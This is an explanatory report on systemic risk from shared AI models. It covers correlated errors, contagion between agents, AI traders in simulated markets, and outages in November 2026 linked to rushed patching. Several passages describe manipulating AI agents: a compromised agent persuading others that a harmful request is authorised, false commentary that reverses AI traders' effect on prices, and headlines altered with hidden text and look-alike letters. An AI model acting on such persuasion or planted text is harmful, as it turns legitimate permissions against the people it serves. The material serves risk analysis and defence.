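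Brand names can also mislead customers who buy models from different companies for variety. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so buying both would have added almost no variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They then divided the remainder by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they agree completely. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement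 and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes on both question sets. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar training methods contribute. It was not mainly due to harder questions, but the researchers did not establish its cause.

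These findings have limits. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers would tempt any careful reader, and people who sit the same exam also make similar mistakes. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for the same answer. Both leaderboard comparisons used multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025, so they don't show how often today's agents take the same harmful action at the same time. An agreement rate of 60 per cent is not the same as a correlation of 0.6, so it can't be used as the correlation in the formula for the risk floor.

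Kim and colleagues did estimate the correlation between models' errors in another test, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human rating. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. At that level, the average rating of 20 models would still have about two-thirds of the error variance of a single model. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in a human rating shifts the measured errors of both models in a pair by the same amount, which makes them look more alike.

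Shared mistakes also make AI systems less reliable at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were right, and each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of those from a more capable model made by Meta. Suppose an AI programmer makes 100 faulty software changes in a month. An AI reviewer that catches 90 per cent of faults should let 10 through, but if it has the same blind spots as the programmer and catches only half, it will let 50 through.

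### How a better shared model can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. The usual case against monoculture assumes instead that a shared, more accurate model improves decisions in normal times but makes rare failures much worse.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy above the recruiters' at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but both would be better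 off if both used their recruiters.

In a simplified example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, two of whom are equally good and one unsuitable. A recruiter ranks the unsuitable candidate top 20 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 40 per cent. The algorithm does better, ranking that candidate top 10 per cent of the time, second 45 per cent and last 45 per cent. If both firms use recruiters, each has a 26 per cent chance of hiring the unsuitable candidate. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance falls to 18 per cent and its rival's rises to 28 per cent, so the rival has a reason to switch too. Once both have switched, each has a 27.5 per cent chance, which is higher than when both used recruiters.

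The damage falls on the firm that chooses second. It has to take the second name on a list whose errors have already shaped the first choice, instead of using an independent ranking. One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions makes an independent ranking valuable: when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on the same list. Their other condition is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate.

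The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of overall welfare in a related kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas by simulating firms that used real language models to rank real résumés. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants and each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been poor candidates for every firm. When firms competed to fill one post each, they did worst among the AI-based markets if they all used the same model. They did best if they used the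 latest models from different companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the lost variety.

### Faults that pass between agents

A fault can spread between AI agents when one acts on another's output. For example, a forecasting agent's mistake might lead a retailer's agent to order too much stock, and a supplier's agent might then take the large order as a sign of rising demand. The branching number applies here as it does to banks. It equals the number of agents each agent influences, multiplied by the chance that a fault passes along any one link.

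If each agent influences eight others and passes on a fault 10 per cent of the time, then R, the average number of agents to which each faulty agent passes the fault, is 0.8. One fault then leads to an average of five, including the first. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, R is 1.2 and a cascade can keep growing. At that rate, cutting each agent's links from eight to five lowers R to 0.75 and the average total to four.

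Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this arithmetic for large fleets of agents. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary. They assume that links between agents are random and that each one passes on a fault independently, with the same probability. If R is above one, a large outbreak then reaches a share S of the fleet, where

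S = 1 − e^(−RS)

An agent escapes a fault only if none of its links passes the fault to it. When a share S of the fleet is faulty, the probability of escape is e^(−RS), where R is the average number of agents to which one faulty agent passes the fault early in an outbreak. If R is 1.2, S is about 31 per cent. A single initial fault also has about a 31 per cent chance of starting such an outbreak, and otherwise it dies out early. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups of equal size would limit the outbreak to about 8 per cent of all agents, but only if the fault starts in one group. An attacker who can enter all four groups can get around that limit.

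Agents can also influence one another through ordinary language. Instead of breaking into another agent, a compromised agent may be able to persuade it that a harmful request is authorised. The second agent will then carry out the request using its own legitimate permissions. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, technical links alone give a branching number of 0.8, which looks safe because it is below 1, but persuasion adds 0.4 and brings the total to 1.2. A company that isolates its networks but lets its agents exchange messages freely could miss this danger.

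The two numbers should be added together only if a persuaded agent can then spread the fault by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the threshold depends on the larger of the two numbers, and this fleet stays below it. Nagaraj and Lee think the first case, which is more dangerous, is common where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action may itself be writing something that other agents will read.

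Common exposure makes contagion among AI systems worse. A message that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others, so a fleet built on a single model is likely to pass on faults more easily than a mixed one. The assumption that links work independently would also fail, because the same message would tend to succeed or fail everywhere.

### What a fleet of agents cannot diversify away

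Nagaraj and Lee also prove a version of the risk floor for rare disasters. They assume that each agent's losses have a private part, independent of the other agents' losses, and a part caused by a shock to the model they share. As the fleet grows, the private losses average out. The average loss per agent in the worst cases then approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

where M is the loss that the shock causes each agent, p is its probability, μ is the average private loss and 1 − τ is the share of cases that counts as the worst. The formula holds if p is no larger than that share.

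Suppose a shared shock has a probability of 0.5 per cent and causes each agent a loss of 100, while private losses average 1 per agent. The expected loss per agent is only 1.5. But the shock accounts for half of the worst 1 per cent of cases, so the average loss per agent in those cases is 51, however many agents there are. Without the shared shock, that average would fall towards 1 as the number of agents grew.

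Agents that respond to one another can magnify a shared shock. If each agent's loss increases by a fraction λ of the others' average loss, the fleet's average loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), so it doubles when λ is 0.5. Without a shared shock, a constant λ makes losses larger but no less predictable in a large fleet.

Agents' losses can rise together even if they all use different models. This would happen if λ rises in difficult conditions because agents defer more to one another under pressure. With private losses averaging 1, an increase in λ from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the fleet's average loss from 1.25 to 5. Dividing the agents into groups that face separate conditions could prevent this. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that λ rises under pressure a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which AI agents copied others less than human professionals did, but no experiment has tested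 whether agents become more deferential under stress.

Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are all illustrative, and none are calibrated to a real market or deployment. Their proofs show what follows if a shared shock exists, but not how likely or costly one is. Studies of correlated errors make such a shock plausible, but a shared mistake on an exam question is very different from thousands of agents making the same disastrous payment. The proofs are more useful for comparing remedies, since they show that adding agents of the same kind will not lower the floor.

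Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that only measures taken in advance, not monitoring, can reduce the floor for irreversible harm. This follows from their assumption that a monitor acts only after the harmful action. The assumption does not hold if, for example, a bank holds large payments for ten minutes before they become final, because a monitor then has time to stop them. The conclusion is strongest for actions that take effect immediately, so it is partly an argument for adding delays.

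### The case for sharing a model

When 100 organisations share a model, its developer can also correct a fault for all of them on the same day. If they used 100 different models, each developer would have to find and fix its own faults, and some would be slow or lack the skills. A large developer can afford more testing too, and a problem that one customer reports can lead to a fix for the rest.

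Suppose 100 organisations use AI models, and every model develops one serious fault a year. If each organisation uses a different model and each fault takes ten days to repair, the organisations spend a total of 1,000 days a year with a faulty model, but only two or three are affected on a typical day. If they all share one model and its developer repairs the fault in two days, the total falls to 200 days, but all 100 organisations are affected at the same time. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether society can manage without all of them at once.

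Accuracy can also be a reason to share a model. In the earlier calculation, the average error of 100 systems with a correlation of 0.3 had a variance of 0.307. A single shared model with an error variance of 0.2 would be more accurate, even though every user would make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' simulated firms benefited from accuracy in a similar way.

Central repair has limits, however. A developer can't update copies that customers have downloaded and run themselves, and a repair comes too late if the harm is already irreversible. The channel that delivers repairs can also deliver faults. In 2024, a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. Zurich and St. Gallen use this outage as an example of shared dependence, although Cueto notes that it was not directly related to AI. Developers can reduce this danger by sending each update to a small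 group of customers first. That will catch faults that appear quickly, but not a blind spot that stays harmless until conditions change, by which time every customer may be using the same model.

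## Do AI traders make markets more or less stable?

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a futures contract tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). The economist Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues studied the trading records and found that a large automated program was selling the contract at the time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, kept trading much as they did on ordinary days. They made the fall worse but did not start it.

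Those programs followed fixed rules. Traders that run on language models can read the news, weigh an argument and change strategy, so they might correct a falling price or join the selling. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly in finance than in any other sector, partly because they can build a laboratory market in which they know the right price. In most of these experiments, AI traders keep prices closer to the right price than people or random traders do. But they can fail together when they all receive the same false information or start to follow one another's forecasts. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations.

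### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy others, which can be sensible. Suppose each investor has a private tip about whether a share is worth buying, and each tip is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two investors get tips to buy, and they do. A third, whose tip is not to buy, can infer that two of the three tips were to buy. That leaves a 70 per cent chance that the share is good, so the third investor buys too, and so does everyone after that, regardless of their own tips. If the share is bad, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two tips are both wrong and everyone buys it. Each purchase raises the share price, though, which usually limits this herding.

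In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a 2009 experiment on herding, in which 32 financial professionals traded an asset of unknown value using a private signal and the record of earlier trades. Hansen and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, gave the same instructions to four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged the results. The models followed their private signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The professionals made the same trade regardless of their signal about 20 per cent of the time. The models did so at most 9 per cent of the time, and in those cases they traded against the crowd.

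The models relied too heavily on their own signals and overlooked what earlier trades revealed about other traders' information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models set their signals aside more often when doing so was profitable, but they still tended not to follow the crowd. A bank would probably give its trading models similar guidance, so the original results may overstate how independently they would trade in practice.

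The models' rationality also depended on familiar labels. They made very few rational decisions when a red signal meant that the asset was probably valuable and a green signal meant that it probably wasn't.

Liu raises a more basic objection in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a conference discussion with the same title as the paper. Almost everything an AI trader knows is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private information. If 100 AI traders read the same company report and all decide to sell, none has copied another, but the price still falls as if they had. Hansen and Lee accept that their definition of herding is narrow and leave the effects of shared models to other research. Liu also points out that their human benchmark is old, and wonders whether finance professionals who help train the models have taught them not to herd.

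Other experiments are less reassuring. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents made recommendations after seeing those of other agents. Every model moved away from its independent judgment. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so about as much as people had in an earlier experiment on music downloads, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, did so more than eight times as much. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, and neither involved a market.

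*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents told to herd in a simulated stock market were hardly more likely than others to adopt the majority's trading style. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI traders, cites another study in which models largely copied whatever analyst's rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. AI traders may therefore resist following other traders but still defer to an opinion in the documents they read.

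### Smaller bubbles in the laboratory

Herding matters mainly because it can push prices far from what an asset is worth. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a kind of market where people are known to produce bubbles. Traders could hold cash, which earned 5 per cent per period, or shares, which each paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period. After 30 periods, they could redeem each share for 14. Since 14 in cash also earned 0.7 per period, a share was worth 14 throughout.

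Henning and colleagues filled each AI market with 20 copies of one model and compared the results with 19 markets of human traders. The average human price typically missed the true value by about 21, more than the share was worth. The typical error was about 0.7 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 5 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the least accurate model. But xAI's Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the true value before recovering.

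The researchers also ran three markets that mixed all six models. The price stayed close to 14 in two of them, and the third produced a bubble smaller than the usual human one. Three runs are too few to estimate how often mixed markets would produce bubbles. The AI traders used less varied strategies than people did. This is harmless while the shared strategy works, but when it fails, fewer traders are left to take the other side of a trade.

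### When every trader reads the same commentary

Ross and colleagues examined that danger in two steps, first testing whether different models trade alike for reasons other than a gap between an asset's price and its true value. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied this gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views, and averaged five decisions from each model in each scenario. They then subtracted each model's estimated response to the price gap and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

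The leftover behaviour was more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in mistakes on exam questions. Having the same developer made no detectable difference to the correlation.

A single model's leftover behaviour had a variance of 0.021. Averaging many models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, the risk floor for this group. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between the models' leftover behaviour.

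Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the link with capability is less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Averaging five decisions removes some of each model's random variation, which makes the models look more alike than they would in single trades. The leftover behaviour also includes sensible responses to price trends and analysts' views, so two models that agree about those may both be right.

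In the second step, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The AI traders in each market all used the same model and traded alongside "noise traders", who placed random orders. As the AI traders' share of the market grew, prices tracked the true value more closely.

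In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general tests, had the largest gap because it traded most cautiously when it detected a mispriced asset.

The AI traders steadied the market because they received an estimate of the asset's true value, while the noise traders traded at random. The experiment shows that AI traders will act on a good estimate when they have one. In a real market, they would have to find that estimate themselves, which is harder than acting on it.

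Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Under these conditions, adding AI traders made prices less accurate. The average pricing error was five to seven times as large in markets made up entirely of AI traders as in markets with only noise traders. When the commentary was neutral, every order the AI traders placed moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 per cent for the Gemini model, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet, so most of Sonnet's orders pushed the price the wrong way.

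Much of this error follows from the instructions. The commentary cast doubt on the estimate and also included an instruction to use a lower one. If all the traders had followed it, the price would have moved toward about 77 to 80 when the asset was worth 100. The more informative result is that three different models followed anonymous commentary over the estimate they were given often enough to reverse their effect on the market.

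The simulation also left out much of what limits such errors in practice. It had only one asset, and no trader had independent information. In a real market, a fund that knew the commentary was false could buy the asset cheaply and push its price back up, if it had enough money to outlast the other traders. Ross and colleagues also ran each version of this test only three times.

The researchers also did not vary the number of traders or compare the damage done by strong and weak models across a wide range. They showed that capable models behave more alike and, separately, that traders with the same false information fail together, but not that greater capability causes the larger failure. Mixing models might not have helped much in this case, because every trader would still have read the same commentary.

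People also fall for shared misinformation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lectures on financial stability, Danielsson (2026) recalls that in 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news of Napoleon's death, and the London market rallied until the fraud came to light. AI could make such a fraud cheaper and faster. A convincing fake video of a failing bank can reach every trading system within seconds.

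Subtler manipulation can work too. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered headlines on a single day, using hidden text and near-identical letters. This reduced the AI traders' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.7. The experiment measured losses only for individual trading strategies, so it does not show whether the attack would destabilise a whole market.

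### Mixed markets and traders that adapt

Real markets contain many kinds of traders, which might be expected to steady them. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that mixing AI models can make a market unpredictable instead. They recreated an experiment from 2008 in which six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 and cash earned 5 per cent, so its true value was 60. The price in each round was

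(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, but about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so a forecast that is far too high turns out to be nearly right. The pull back towards 60 is weak, and traders who expect a rise can easily overwhelm it. In the original experiment, which had human participants, five of six markets produced bubbles.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 AI models in markets where all six participants were copies of the same model. Five models produced bubbles, one of them in only 40 per cent of its markets. Three stayed at or very near 60, the asset's fundamental value, and the other seven avoided bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Models of middling ability seemed most prone to bubbles, because they could project an accelerating trend but did not work out the asset's value. One such model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, stopped producing bubbles when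 the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers next put six different models into one market. Only two of them had produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, yet bubbles formed in about half of the 50 mixed-market runs. Some appeared after 25 calm rounds, so early stability did not reliably predict later stability. Two other models had stayed near 60 when trading with copies of themselves. If they had kept forecasting 60 in the mixed market, prices could not have climbed as high as they did, so they must have changed their strategy in response to the other models.

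Saxena and colleagues placed either Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when this earned them little.

Replacing one of six copies of Qwen3-14B with another model slowed the bubble in one case and sharpened it in the other. With all six copies, the bubble took an average of 6.6 rounds to peak and 8.6 to lose half its height. Replacing one copy with GPT-5 Mini slowed both stages to 9.2 rounds, while replacing it with Gemini 3 Flash shortened them to 6.1 and 5.9. Gemini did this by predicting what the other traders would predict, and it earned 536 points per round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. A firm choosing between the two on profit would pick Gemini, even though it made the market more volatile.

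All three models that stayed near 60 showed some sign of knowing the 2008 experiment or its findings, which may partly explain their steady results. Gemini sometimes mentioned the price formula, which it had not been given. Saxena and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the main results, since none of the models knew how high the original bubbles had risen. OpenAI's o3 also recognised the experiment and still produced a bubble every time. The finding about mixed markets is also limited, because it comes from a single combination of six models, and markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B always produced bubbles.

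### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in what ties the price to the asset's true value. Henning and colleagues promised traders a fixed payment at the end, and Ross and colleagues gave them an estimate of the value in every round. Prices stayed close to the true value in both experiments, though in the second only until the misleading commentary discredited the estimate. In Saxena's market, traders earned money by forecasting what others would forecast, and many AI models chased the trend, as people do. AI traders may therefore do more to steady the price of a government bond close to repayment than the share price of a fashionable technology company, whose value depends on guesses about the distant future.

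The studies also compare AI traders with different groups. Random traders are easy to beat, and the financial professionals in a 2009 laboratory experiment are harder, but neither comparison shows how AI traders would differ from the mix of people and conventional algorithms that sets prices today. The models also change quickly. Those that Henning and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and models that Saxena and colleagues tested a year later showed almost the full range of behavior, from perfectly steady to wildly speculative.

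Tests in live markets could settle some of this, but few have been done. In Alpha Arena, a public contest, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Ren and colleagues report that most of them lost money over a short season and that their stated confidence did not predict their results. Six small accounts can't move a market, so the contest provides little evidence about stability. Economists can measure herding from trading records, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had done so for live trading by AI agents. They also found none that recorded how agents at different firms acted together, which a single firm could not do from its own records.

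### Speed, uniformity and crises

Regulators have to act before such evidence arrives. In December 2025 the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, published a report on what AI could change. The report, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, ranks 11 features of AI by how many of five familiar sources of financial risk each one worsens. The five sources are:

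- funding that investors can withdraw faster than a bank can sell its assets
- common exposure
- links between institutions
- services that nobody else can provide
- heavy borrowing.

The difficulty of monitoring AI ranks first because it worsens all five risks. The concentration of AI among a few providers and the uniformity of their models tie for second, as each worsens four. Excessive trust ranks fourth and speed fifth.

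The ranking does not measure severity. Cecchetti and colleagues say that a feature linked to two sources of risk could be more dangerous than one linked to four. The order also depends on how they divided the features. They put difficulty monitoring complex AI at the top and difficulty explaining its outputs at the bottom, although both stem largely from the same complexity.

Monitoring AI traders already raises practical concerns. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which leading models, given identical inputs, repeated their decisions between 50 and 96 per cent of the time. An investigator may therefore be unable to reproduce the trade that started a crash.

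Some of the uniformity in finance predates AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers have long learned the same theories from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers provide more than half of financial risk management software. They also note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. But they worry that AI could extend the very fast reactions of high-frequency traders to the rest of the financial system.

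They conclude that existing financial rules are mostly adequate, with some adjustments. They suggest recalibrating the capital and liquid assets that institutions must hold, strengthening the circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast, and adapting central banks' emergency lending. They also suggest labeling financial products that use AI, making AI providers and users bear some of the risk, and giving supervisors more staff and better technology.

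These measures would have different effects. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, and a pause in trading slows traders' reactions to one another. A label may inform customers, but it won't make the models less alike. Competition policy could reduce the dependence on a few providers, although EU financial regulators have no direct power over AI companies, most of which are based outside the EU.

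Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, is more pessimistic. He argues that banks try to make a profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and to survive on the remaining one. When a shock arrives, a bank must either stay in the market or run, which means selling assets and withdrawing funding before others do. An AI system will steady the market if it stays, and may even buy, but if it runs it will try to be first, because the slowest suffer most. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

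Faster crises can lead banks to sell sooner. Suppose selling early costs a bank 5, while not selling costs it 100 if a crisis follows and nothing if it doesn't. The bank should sell once it puts the chance of a crisis above 5 per cent. If there is an even chance that the central bank will step in before any damage is done, the expected loss in a crisis falls to 50, and the bank can wait until the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, while officials still respond at human speed. If a bank's AI calculates that help won't arrive in time, it will go back to selling at 5 per cent.

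This is worse when banks all use the same model. If ten banks make separate estimates, some will put the risk at 3 per cent and others at 8 per cent, so some will buy what others sell. If they share a model, they may all pass the threshold together and find no buyers. They don't need to communicate for this to happen, since each system can treat the first sales as a warning. Danielsson compares this to August 2007, when funds with the same strategies sold their holdings at the same time. He adds that people will trust AI most after a long calm, although it has learned least about the rare events in which a mistake would cost the most.

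Danielsson's mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how often AI would choose to run. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a related decision, in which investors choose whether to withdraw money from a fund while unsure what others will do. Investors that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error from rewards, coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Investors that used language models formed differing beliefs about what would happen, so their behaviour was harder to predict but less uniform than Danielsson fears.

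## Has AI already caused large failures?

AI has directly caused some small outages, but the best-documented large failures of recent years began with ordinary faults, such as a software bug or a flood of network messages. AI may have contributed to others indirectly. In November 2026, banks and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly told members of Congress that they had disrupted their own systems by rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. If so, AI added to the pressure on the people who run these systems but didn't make the mistake itself. This explanation is plausible for the banks and the NSA, but it doesn't fit what investigators have found about that month's two largest outages, which hit Microsoft's email service and American air traffic control.

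### Microsoft's email and the grounding of US flights

On 12 November 2026, many Microsoft 365 customers lost their email for almost a full day. A Windows defect had been dormant since an update in July. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions together exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had shifted to the email system's gateway servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Without the defect, the system would have handled all three.

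In one Microsoft email outage, maintenance had cut gateway capacity by 14 per cent, and more than 80 per cent of the affected gateways eventually failed, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). When overloaded gateways stopped responding, the service automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. Losing 14 per cent of capacity adds only about 16 per cent to the load on each remaining server, but if 80 per cent of servers fail, each remaining one must carry five times its previous load. The branching number, which is the average number of further failures that each failure causes, therefore rises as the cascade grows.

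*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Microsoft 365 outage reached 74 countries. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues amid accelerated AI bug discovery* (Deutscher, 2026) says that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. That figure is probably too high, because some customers had partial or intermittent access, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that failed.

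Microsoft first attributed the outage to two bugs, one of which had appeared only the day before, but in its final report, dated 20 November, it attributes the outage to the single dormant defect and the three conditions. Its tests missed the problem partly because newer servers were more vulnerable than those in its test laboratories, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

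The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for about five hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains its communications network, had been replacing copper wiring with optical fibre at a site in Arkansas. Soon after technicians switched on a new router there, it began making thousands of connection attempts, which overloaded older parts of the network. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned.

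Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, according to Daily Press' *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The problem affected both primary and backup lines, so the duplicate equipment gave little protection. Technicians traced the problem to two sources and disabled both. Airlines then needed about three days to clear the backlog. Reported cancellations range from 8,200 on the Friday alone to nearly 20,000, presumably because the counts cover different periods.

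The organisations involved still disagree about the cause, but none of their three explanations involves AI. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the fibre upgrade. Juniper Networks, which makes the new routers, says they worked normally, as Vasile (2026) reports in *L3Harris*. L3Harris has an obvious interest in blaming the equipment, and Juniper in blaming something else. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told Congress on 1 December that the preliminary cause was a "bad installation". A fault in the main fibre line had prevented the router from configuring itself, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026).

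### The banks, the NSA and others

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble reaching their accounts and making payments. The bank blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware and restored service within hours. Payments between Chase and other banks also slowed, including some sent through Zelle, a transfer service owned by several large banks. In *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) quote a Chase spokesman as saying this was "not a systemic issue".

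He was right in the sense that the wider payment system kept working. The fault spread only to transactions that involved Chase, so the branching number appears to have been low. It is less clear how many banks had faults of their own. Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America's own services were working, but other news outlets list Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages that week.

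The remaining failures were smaller or less well explained. For 30 minutes, United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use, which affected fewer than 150 flights. Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay services also failed. On 17 November the NSA lost NSANet, the internal network on which its staff exchange classified information. Officials ruled out a cyberattack but gave no other public explanation. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials had also looked closely at the other outages and found no attack behind them.

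### Did rushed fixes cause some of these outages?

Software companies and their customers now use AI to search code for security flaws. It works much faster than people, so it finds more flaws, and developers must write more patches. Organisations have to install these patches quickly, because attackers have similar AI tools and a published patch can show them where to look. Each patch therefore gets less testing, and a faulty one is more likely to reach a live system. If a supplier sends a faulty patch to all its customers at the same time, it can cause all their systems to fail.

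By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws*.

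Suppose a bank has 400 hours a month for testing and receives 200 patches, so it can spend two hours on each. If the number of patches rises eightfold to 1,600, it has 15 minutes for each. If one installed patch in 2,000 causes an outage, the bank's outages rise from about one a year to about ten. If hurried testing also doubles the share of bad patches that get through, the bank has about 19 outages a year. The real increase may be smaller because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, although each bundle then changes more code.

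VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed much the same. In this example, that would be about 22 of the 1,600. A bank doesn't know which 22, so it has to guess which patches to install immediately and which can wait, and a wrong guess could let an attacker in.

Patching can also make failures coincide, even if no two organisations install the same bad patch. When AI exposes a flaw in widely used software, hundreds of companies patch their systems in the same few weeks. Some of those changes will cause outages, and the outages will cluster because the companies share a deadline, which is a form of common exposure.

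The evidence that this happened in November comes mostly from private conversations. Three people familiar with them told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. Stanciuc summarised that story and noted that her publication had not verified it. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA and banking outages. Warner's office could have learned this from the same conversations, so the two accounts may not be independent.

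Clayton gave a similar explanation in public, saying that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, also attributed some of the outages to a "deluge of patches". His company sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Bank of America had already hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Banks were clearly under pressure, but a heavy workload doesn't show that a particular patch caused a particular outage.

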